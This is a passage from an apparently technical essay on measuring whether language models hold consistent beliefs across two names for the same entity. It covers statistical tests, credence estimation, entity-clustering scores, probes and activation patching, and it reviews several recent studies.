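|---|---|---|
| Changes with the name | 40 | 140 |
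| Does not change with the name | 30 | 790 |

The excess is 11 percentage points, but some of it might be chance. Because the same pairs supply both rates, the right test is a paired one, such as McNemar's. It ignores the 40 pairs that changed both times and the 790 that never changed, because they don't help to distinguish the effect of the name from that of the wording. In the other 170 pairs, only one of the two changes altered the answer. If names mattered no more than wording, about 85 of these should have changed only with the name. The actual number was 140, and the test measures how surprising that is:

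*z* = (140 − 30) / √(140 + 30) = 8.4

If there were no real difference, chance would produce a value beyond about 2 in either direction less than 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the excess runs from about 8.5 to 13.5 points. These calculations treat the pairs as independent. A researcher who asks ten questions about Guetta should analyse them as a group, because one unfamiliar alias could change all ten answers.

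The next step is to divide the pairs by the model's identity belief.

| Model's identity belief | Pairs | Changed with the name | Changed with the wording | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms the identity | 600 | 72 (12%) | 36 (6%) | 6 points |
| Denies it or is unsure | 400 | 108 (27%) | 34 (8.5%) | 18.5 points |

The excess is smaller where the model affirms the identity, but it is still unlikely to be due to chance. If 52 of these pairs changed only with the name and 16 only with the wording, *z* is 4.4. The larger excess among the other 400 pairs is consistent with the model not knowing the identity. Overall, names produced 110 more changes than rewording did, and only 36 of these were in pairs where the model might have failed to use an identity it knew.

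Even 36 may be too many, because some of the affirmations could be guesses. Suppose the model also affirms 20 percent of the false pairs. If it guesses "yes" equally often for true identities it doesn't know, it knows 500 of them and guessed right on another 100. If names have the same effect on those 100 as on the pairs it got wrong, they account for about 18 of the 36 extra changes. The other 18 are an excess of about 3.5 points over the 500 pairs it knows. The researcher would want a larger sample before concluding much from that.

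### Questions that change when the name changes

In some questions, replacing a name with another name for the same thing changes the correct answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives several examples. "Istanbul" has eight letters, but "Constantinople", another name for the same city, doesn't. The sentence "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli", another name for the same painter, because "so" refers to whichever name the sentence uses.

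Reports of belief are more controversial. If a model outputs that Lois Lane believes Superman can fly, but not that Clark Kent can, the output may simply reflect a respectable view in the philosophy of language.

Words such as "necessarily" and "could have" can make the correct answer depend on whether a question uses a name or a description. Prince, who founded Paisley Park Records, could have decided never to start a record label. But "Could the founder of Paisley Park Records never have founded a record label?" can be read so that the answer is no, because nobody can found a particular label without founding one. The researcher should therefore leave out questions about names, beliefs and possibilities, and ask about plain facts such as where someone was born. A description should also refer to the same thing throughout the test. "The president of France" may refer to one person in the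 model's training texts and another by the time of the experiment.

Even a simple question can change meaning when the name in it changes. A question about the population of Constantinople may seem to be about the Middle Ages, while the same question about Istanbul seems to be about the present. Adding a year to both versions removes this difference.

### Names with two bearers

When two things share a name, a model may answer about the wrong one even if the question makes sense only for the other. Sedova and colleagues tested for this with 49 names, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing, that could refer either to a company or to something else. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. When the prompt made the intended meaning explicit, as in "fruit Apple", the models could describe both.

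The researchers then asked for a property that only one reading could have. Asked for the gender of Amazon, Mixtral replied that Amazon is a company and has no gender, although it could describe the mythological Amazon. To find out which reading each model preferred, the researchers had it sort a list of names into groups. This is how often the models then chose the reading that fitted the question:

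| | Type not stated | Type stated |
|---|---|---|
| Model's preferred reading | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| Other reading | 74.5% | 85.1% |

The scoring checked only which reading the model chose, so a wrong date for the right Disney still counted as correct. These figures are old, and newer models may do much better. But they show that a tester can't always rely on the question alone to settle which bearer of the name the model's answer is about, or even on an explicit label when the other bearer is much better known.

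Asking the model whether a name is ambiguous is not a good filter either, since only Llama 3 recognised the ambiguity of all 49 names. It is better to ask, in a new conversation, for a short description of the person under each name. If the model describes Jack Back as the star of *School of Rock*, it has probably confused him with Jack Black. Adding "the musician" to the question can also help, but it should go before both names because it also hints at the person's occupation.

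### Agreement on a wrong answer

Nishida and colleagues count two wrong answers as consistent, even if they conflict. A model that says Guetta was born in Lyon and Jack Back in Marseille is wrong both times, and if it believes they are the same man, it has also contradicted itself. Researchers should therefore compare the answers with each other as well as with the correct answer.

Two answers may also match because the model guesses a default, such as "actor" for any unfamiliar person. Asking for the occupations of a few hundred invented people would reveal such a default. Lucky matches are less likely when a question has many possible answers, as when asking for a date of birth.

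Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly under the usual name creates a different error, because it makes guessing look like a loss from changing the name. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses at random among four answers. It will be right under the usual name a quarter of the time, and on those questions it will be wrong under the second name three quarters of the time. It would be wrong just as often if the researcher repeated the question under the usual name. The noise measurement must therefore use the same selected questions and start from the same first answer.

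A gap between the names may also come from memorised test questions, as Gallifant and colleagues suspected with medical exams. New questions about the same facts help distinguish this from a split. If the gap disappears on these, memorisation probably caused it.

### Measuring a credence

Counting changed answers is enough to find a split, but applying the limit on the gap between two credences requires a numerical value for each. There are four common ways to get these values.

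| Method | What the researcher does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probability of "true" or "yes" as the next token | Not every company provides it, and a free answer can have several correct wordings |
| Repeated sampling | Asks many times and counts the answers | Needs many samples and depends on the settings |
| Stated numbers | Asks for a probability | Models often state near certainty |
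| Bets | Finds the price at which the model stops buying a bet | Models often bet against their stated beliefs |

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared the first three, mainly on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. In the sampling method, the model answered each question 16 times, and its confidence in an answer was the share of replies that meant the same thing. The gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect, was 0.25 for sampling and between 0.70 and 0.78 for the other two. Sampling was also much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

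Nearly all the stated numbers and token probabilities were close to certainty, whether the answer was right or wrong. The stated confidences in different answers to one question added up to about 6 on average, when they should add up to 1. Such numbers can hide a split, because a model that says it is 99 percent sure of any claim will give the same credence under both names. A useful check is to ask about two claims that cannot both be true, such as that Jack Back was born in Paris and that he was born in London.

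Other work is less negative about some of these methods. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review in which token probabilities were more reliable than stated confidence, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that stated probabilities were relatively good in highly capable models. The best method probably varies with the model, so a researcher should test several methods on questions with known answers before comparing names.

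One problem with sampling is that the estimate of a model's credence depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model outputs less probable words. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. At a temperature of 1, it will output "yes" 70 percent of the time. At 0.5, the setting Matta and colleagues used, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, so it will output "yes" 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent of the time. At 0, it will always output "yes".

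Sampled confidence is also imprecise. Rewording a question changed it by 0.163 on average. If a model's identity belief is 0.95, its credences under the two names can coherently differ by at most 0.05, so a single wording under each name cannot show that they differ by too much. Part of the variation is chance in the 16 replies. For a credence near 0.5, reducing the standard error of the difference between two names to 0.02 would take about 1,250 replies under each name. Those replies should also cover many wordings, because repeating one wording would only give a more precise estimate for that wording.

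Matta and colleagues also point out that how often a model gives an answer may not equal its credence in that answer, and taking more samples cannot fix this. In their test, confidence in a two-hop question was higher than confidence in its second step alone 31 percent of the time, even though the prompt for the second step supplied the answer to the first. When sampled confidences break the laws of probability, as these do, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the frequencies misrepresent them.

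Bets are most useful as a check on the other methods. The researcher can offer the model a choice between €10 if Jack Back is a DJ and a 60 percent chance of €10, then vary the percentage until the model switches. In principle, the switching point is its credence. But given the mismatches that Pal and colleagues found, a gap that appears only in bets is weak evidence of a split. If two unrelated methods show the gap, it is much less likely to be a product of the measurement.

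### Two published tests of consistent belief

Some tests developed for other purposes look as if they might reveal a split. *Neighbor-Consistency Belief*, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, measures whether a model knows the facts around an answer as well as the answer itself. These *neighbours* include things one would need to know about the answer, things that follow from it, and related topics. If *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the figures for its *m* neighbours, the score is:

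*p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

The part in brackets, with its exponent, is the geometric mean of the neighbours' scores, which falls sharply when one score is low. If the model always gets the main question right and its scores on three neighbours are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.63.

Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts, each with an average of almost eight neighbouring questions. They sampled 30 answers to each main question and 10 to each neighbour. They included the neighbours because repeated answers to the main question can make a belief look firmer than it is. Qwen3-30B answered 995 of the main questions correctly all 30 times, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 percent when the prompt contained misleading material. In one case, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical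 Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading that other AI agents had chosen him.

Models were less easily misled about facts with high scores. The researchers took questions that each of four models had answered with perfect consistency and compared the 35 percent with the highest scores to the 35 percent with the lowest. When the prompt included misleading remarks from other agents, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percent in the high group and 23 to 29 percent in the low group. The score therefore measures something that asking the same question repeatedly does not.

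The score would still miss many splits, because the neighbours are facts about the answer. For example, the answer to "Who records as Jack Back?" is David Guetta, so the neighbours would be facts about Guetta, such as where he was born. A model that got them all right would receive a perfect score, yet it might be unable to say where *Jack Back* was born, which is the failure that would indicate a split. The score also depends only on correct answers, so a low one may mean that the model knows little about Guetta under any name.

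A researcher could adapt the measure by calculating it separately for each name, with the same neighbours. A high score under "David Guetta" and a low one under "Jack Back" would suggest that a whole group of facts is attached to one name, not just the one fact someone asked about. That would meet Egan's demand that a claim of fragmentation should predict answers to new questions. The researcher would still need to measure whether the model believes the two names refer to the same person, because a model that didn't know the alias would produce the same scores.

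In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as a conversation grows longer. They use multiple-choice questions designed so that every choice is correct, which keeps a model's skill at finding right answers from being mistaken for consistency. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. The models with that training also made more logical errors, so the researchers conclude that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent text do not always go together.

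This test compares what a model believes earlier and later in one conversation, so a model that treated Guetta and Jack Back as two people throughout could get a perfect score. But questions without a single right answer would be useful in a substitution test. The researcher could describe the same private concert under each name and ask which of four equally suitable halls to book. Knowing more about Guetta wouldn't help the model choose. If its choice changed much more often when the name changed than when only the wording did, the name itself would be affecting the decision.

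## Measuring whether two names share one internal representation

A model's answers can show that it treats two names differently, but not where in the network the difference arises. With an open model, researchers can look for the source by comparing the hidden states that the names produce. These states will almost never be identical, so researchers need a way to decide whether they are similar enough to count as one representation. One way is to check whether the states for mentions of one person are closer to each other than to the states for mentions of anyone else.

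### Grouping mentions by entity

Sakata and colleagues built a test on this idea, using about 160,000 sentences that mention 7,877 entities. It has four steps:

1. Give the model a sentence twice in a row and take the hidden state at the last token of the name in the second copy. The repetition lets the state reflect the words that come after the name.
2. Reduce the state's hundreds or thousands of numbers to 20 with *linear discriminant analysis*. This method looks for directions in which mentions of one entity lie close together and mentions of different entities lie far apart.
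3. Average the reduced states of each entity's mentions to find its centre.
4. Assign every mention to the entity with the nearest centre.

For an entity *e*, let Class(*e*) be the mentions that really refer to it and Cluster(*e*) the mentions assigned to it. The scores are:

- *Purity*: the size of the largest group in Cluster(*e*) that refers to one entity, divided by |Cluster(*e*)|
- *Inverse purity*: |Cluster(*e*) ∩ Class(*e*)| / |Class(*e*)|
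- *F1*: 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Purity is low when an entity's cluster includes mentions of other entities, and inverse purity is low when the entity's own mentions are in other clusters. For a whole dataset, the researchers average purity, weighted by cluster size, and inverse purity, weighted by class size, then calculate F1 from the two averages.

Suppose the reduction left only one number for each mention, and the data covered two people, David Guetta and the actor Jack Black. The numbers are invented.

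| Name in the sentence | Person | Positions of the mentions |
|---|---|---|
| David Guetta | Guetta | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Jack Back | Guetta | 6, 8 |
| Jack Black | Black | 7, 8, 8, 9 |

Guetta's centre is 3 and Black's is 8. Both mentions of "Jack Back" are nearer to 8, so they join Black's cluster.

| | Purity | Inverse purity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guetta | 4/4 = 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Black | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1 | 0.80 |
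| Both together | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.80 |

If Black's four mentions are moved to 19, 20, 20 and 21, every score rises to 1, although "Jack Back" is as far from "David Guetta" as before. A high score therefore shows that no other entity in the data comes between the two names, but the names may still have quite different states. Sakata and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the test cannot detect a confusion of Barack with Michelle Obama if the data include only one of them.

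### Scores for five models

Sakata and colleagues tested five models released between 2019 and 2024. They scored ambiguous names, such as "Oxford" for the city or the university, separately from entities with several names. Each figure in the table, on a scale from 0 to 1, summarises F1 across levels of difficulty at the model's best layer.

| | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
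| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| A random vector for each mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |

FastText is an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so it cannot distinguish two meanings of "Oxford". On varied names its score came within 0.05 of GPT-2's, which suggests that GPT-2's score comes largely from names containing the same words or words with similar meanings. The larger models' lead of about 0.2 is better evidence that they connect names in some other way.

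The score also depends on the layer. For varied names, Llama-2 7B's score rose from 0.29 at layer 0 to 0.82 at layer 8, then fell to 0.64 at layer 32. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word in the later layers interferes with the grouping. For ambiguous names there was no lasting fall, and the score ended at 0.88. A researcher who compared two names only at the last layer might therefore find a gap that was much smaller at layer 8.

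The averages also hide worse results for names that are spelled very differently. The researchers measured the difference between two names by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer name. Turning "David Guetta" into "Jack Back" takes 10 changes, and the longer name has 12 characters, so the pair scores 0.83. All five models did notably worse on pairs that scored above 0.8. For example, Llama-2 7B's F1 was only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also played as Taugrés. So an average of 0.82 is a poor guide to how a model represents pseudonyms.

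To see whether the grouping affects answers, the researchers asked Llama-2 7B for the founding dates and headquarters of 40 organisations, 20 that each had similar names and 20 that each had very different names. For each organisation, they calculated how often its names produced the most common answer. The average was 71 percent for similar names and 39 percent for different ones. They take this as evidence that mixed-up representations cause inconsistent answers. But they chose the organisations by the spelling of their names, not by the model's hidden states, so the result mainly confirms that answers vary more when names differ more. Some of the conflicting answers were also close, such as 1847 for the Holy Cross Brothers and 1845 for the Brothers of Holy Cross.

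### What can inflate the scores

The reduction to 20 numbers is fitted using labels for which entity each name refers to. If "Jack Back" is labeled as Guetta, the method favors directions in which the two names coincide, whether or not the model relies on those directions. This can't explain the whole result, because 7,877 entities share the same 20 directions, which leaves little room to suit any one pair. But Sakata and colleagues describe separate training and test mentions only for their probes, not for the reduction. Their random baseline vectors also had 20 numbers from the start, so they did not test whether the reduction can produce groups by itself. A stricter test would fit the reduction to some entities and score it on others.

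The surrounding sentence can also make the representations of two names more similar. A model that has never connected Taugrés with Baskonia might still place the two names close together if both appear in sentences about Spanish basketball. Putting each name in the same neutral sentence, such as "The next question is about Jack Back", would remove this effect.

Distances also become misleading when vectors have many dimensions. Suppose each entity has 20 mentions, close to the average in the data, and each mention is a vector of *d* random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A mention's squared distance from its own entity's centre is on average *d* × (1 − 1/20), because that centre is an average that includes the mention. Its squared distance from any other entity's centre is on average *d* × (1 + 1/20).

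With 20 dimensions, these averages are 19 and 21, and at least one of the thousands of other centres will usually be nearer than the mention's own by chance. With 4,096 dimensions, the averages are about 3,891 and 4,301, and another centre is almost never nearer. Random vectors had an overall F1 of 0.01 in 20 dimensions and 0.99 in 4,096. Llama-2 7B scored 0.93 in 4,096 dimensions, lower than the random vectors. This is why Sakata and colleagues reduced the states' dimensions. Leaving each mention out when calculating its own centre would address the problem more directly.

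### Probes, patterns of distance and direct distance

Other measures have different weaknesses.

| Measure | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Purity and inverse purity | Mentions are nearer to their own entity's centre than to others | Two distant groups can share a centre |
| Probe trained on both names | A simple classifier can sort mentions by entity | It may learn each name separately |
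| Probe trained on one name and tested on the other | Both names carry the same readable information | The information may be about spelling or topic |
| Representational similarity analysis | Both names have similar distances to other entities | Two similar people can have the same pattern |
| Direct distance | The two states are alike | Later layers may ignore the largest differences and depend on small ones |

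Linear probes in the study by Sakata and colleagues identified entities with an F1 of about 0.9. Their scores, like the grouping scores, peaked about a fifth of the way through the network. A probe's success would be weak evidence that two names share a representation, because the probe can learn to attach the label "Guetta" to both names even if their states have little else in common.

*Representational similarity analysis* compares patterns of distances between representations. Sakata and colleagues used it to compare models, and found that the Llama models and Mistral arranged entities more similarly to each other than to GPT-2. To compare names, a researcher could list the distances from "Jack Back" to 100 other musicians, do the same for "David Guetta", and correlate the two lists. A high correlation might only mean that the model represents both names as belonging to French DJs.

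Another weakness of a probe that reads whether sentences are true is that its results depend on how the researcher labels the training examples. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured this in sixteen open models in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Then they retrained it with the invented statements counted as true. The retrained probe rejected some true statements that it had accepted before. These made up 2.1 percent of the true statements tested about the locations of cities, 4.5 percent of those about the uses of medicines and 32.7 percent of those about the definitions of words. When they counted random vectors as true instead, the shares were 1.8, 0.9 and 2.6 percent,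 so for cities the invented statements caused only slightly more of these rejections than noise did.

The hidden states stayed the same and only the probe changed. So if a probe marks "David Guetta is a DJ" as true and "Jack Back is a DJ" as false, a researcher should retrain the probe on different examples before attributing the conflict to the model.

The models' answers were most stable for definitions, the subject on which the probe was least stable. When the prompt began with 100 of the invented statements, the models stopped affirming 36.3 percent of the true statements about cities and 21.4 percent of the true definitions. Part of this difference arises because they had initially affirmed more of the statements about cities. Of the truths they had initially affirmed, they stopped affirming 59 percent for cities, 53 percent for definitions and 66 percent for medicines. Dies and colleagues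 did not test whether probes and answers also differ in this way for aliases.

### Information a probe can read and information the model uses

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the later layers produce the answer "DJ" whenever the first is above zero, whatever the second is. The states (0.1, 5) and (0.1, −5) are 10 apart but lead to the same answer, while (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, 5) are 0.2 apart and lead to different answers. A probe could read the second number perfectly, even though changing it wouldn't affect what the model writes.

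Both halves of this example have counterparts in real models. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared hidden states for the same word in different contexts, using GPT-2 small and Llama and Qwen models. The final-layer states looked similar, but swapping them between contexts largely transferred the predictions too. In *Slot Machines* (2026), a model read a list of people with their traits, such as "Alice is warm", followed by a sentence about Bob. Earlier probing suggested that Alice's trait could be read from the hidden states at both her tokens and Bob's. Patching the states at Alice's tokens made the model report the trait, but patching those at Bob's had almost no effect.

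Keeping two names' states different can also be useful, because some tasks depend on the name itself, such as repeating the name the writer used or counting its letters. Sakata and colleagues question whether perfect grouping would be desirable, since overlap between entities can represent what they have in common, such as being artists. It is better to measure whether two names supply the same facts to the rest of the network.

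*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on aliases. Gopal, Patil and colleagues collected 601 pairs of names, each pair referring to one person, such as a usual name and a pseudonym or birth name. They wrote the names in the Latin script and in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi, and asked several models whether the names in each pair belonged to the same person. In Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1 percent of the true pairs when both names were in Latin script and 8.5 percent when both were in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than 99 percent of the false pairs in both scripts.

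The researchers trained a probe on Qwen's hidden states for pairs in Latin script and tested it on pairs in Devanagari. Its average accuracy on true and false pairs was 93 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for the model's answers. Two further checks make this gap weaker evidence that Qwen knew who the people were and failed to use the knowledge.

A classifier that compared only the spelling and tokens of the names also scored 93 percent. When the researchers chose false pairs whose names were more alike, the probe scored 91 percent and the spelling classifier 80 percent. The hidden states therefore contained information beyond those simple features, but that information could be a subtler spelling pattern or familiarity with the names.

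Qwen's output also reflected much of the information. Its score for "yes" relative to "no" was usually higher for true pairs than for false ones, but still too low for it to answer "yes". Adding one fixed amount to every "yes" score raised its accuracy from 52.5 to 88 percent, so much of the failure came from a strong tendency to answer "no". Researchers who measure an identity belief should therefore compare the scores for true and false pairs as well as counting the answers.

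Gopal and colleagues then used patching on pairs that Qwen rejected in Devanagari but accepted when at least one name was in Latin script. Copying the state at the end of the second name from the successful run into the failed run raised the "yes" score, relative to "no", by 2.7 to 3.2 points on average, depending on the language of the question. Copying the state at the end of the first name had almost no effect. One would expect the comparison to begin at the end of the second name, since the model has not read both names before then.

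When the researchers copied only the part of the state along the probe's direction, the score did not change. Copying the whole state in the same test raised it by 2.5 points in Marathi and 4.9 in English. They caution that the model may still use that direction. The probe could read the right label from both scripts, so the two states may already have had similar values along its direction, in which case copying them would change nothing.

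States taken from runs about the wrong people also helped. In Marathi they helped less than states from runs about the right people, but in Hindi and English the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The copied state may therefore carry a general signal that two names match, rather than information about whose names they are. These tests used only 12 to 24 pairs per language.

### Moving one name's state into the other's place

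Herrmann and Levinstein include use among their conditions for belief, and they point out that use is easy to test when we know what should change. If an experimenter edits the state for "people" from plural to singular, the model should assign "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word. Use is harder to test for beliefs in general, because a belief can affect what a model writes in many ways. Facts about a named person are closer to the easy case, since the state for "David Guetta" should lead the model to give his birthplace when asked.

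Sakata and colleagues ran a simple version of such a test on Llama-2 13B. They put a mention's hidden state in place of "X" in the question "Does X refer to A or B?", where one option was the right entity and the other was its nearest neighbour, such as Nissan for Tesla. With states from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. It did slightly better on entities with higher F1 scores, but the correlation was only 0.18, so the scores accounted for about 3 percent of the variation. How well an entity's mentions group together therefore only weakly predicts whether the model can use them.

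The same placeholder could test for a split between names. A researcher would choose facts that the model states correctly about David Guetta but not about Jack Back, then ask questions such as "Where was X born?", patching each name's state in turn into the position of "X". The placeholder keeps the model from attending to earlier tokens of the original name, which it can still do when one name is patched directly over the other. The table gives invented probabilities for the right answer.

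| State placed at "X" | If the names are split | If they share the fact |
|---|---|---|
| "David Guetta" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Jack Back" | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Another French DJ, born elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The third row is necessary because the state for any French DJ might make a French city more probable. The result would count as a split if, over many facts and several layers, "Jack Back" did no better than the unrelated DJ in that row while "David Guetta" did much better. Joint incoherence alone would not show a split. If both names supplied the fact at "X" but the model still failed on the ordinary question about Jack Back, the cause would be elsewhere, such as in how the model handles the rest of that question.

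Success with "David Guetta" is part of the result and also a check on the method. If his state fails too, the failure of "Jack Back" is hard to interpret, because the layer may be too late or the state may not contain the whole name. The states also need to come from a neutral sentence, since a sentence about Guetta's birthplace could carry the answer into the question. Shi applied the same logic to a description and a name when using a patch to restore two-hop answers.

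Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, tested whether models use single neurons to recall facts about an entity. For each of 200 well-known entities, they looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name, across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of these neurons were in the first six layers. Reversing and amplifying the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities.

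They also replaced names with "X", gave the "X" an average entity's state, and activated one entity's neurons there. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63 percent of the time. When they activated another entity's neuron instead, the figure was 2 percent. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

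In Qwen2.5-7B, most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. Variants of "FBI" also shared a neuron, as did names for Paris in several languages. Yona and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to who or what a name refers to, rather than to a particular string of tokens. But a shared neuron is not enough to show that a model treats two names as one entity. In their list, Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The researchers measured activity at the last token of each name, and the names in each pair end in the same word. Pseudonyms would be a harder test. Spelling could not explain the result if activating the neuron found under "Jack Back" made the model recall facts it had learned under "David Guetta", and activating the neurons of other DJs did not.
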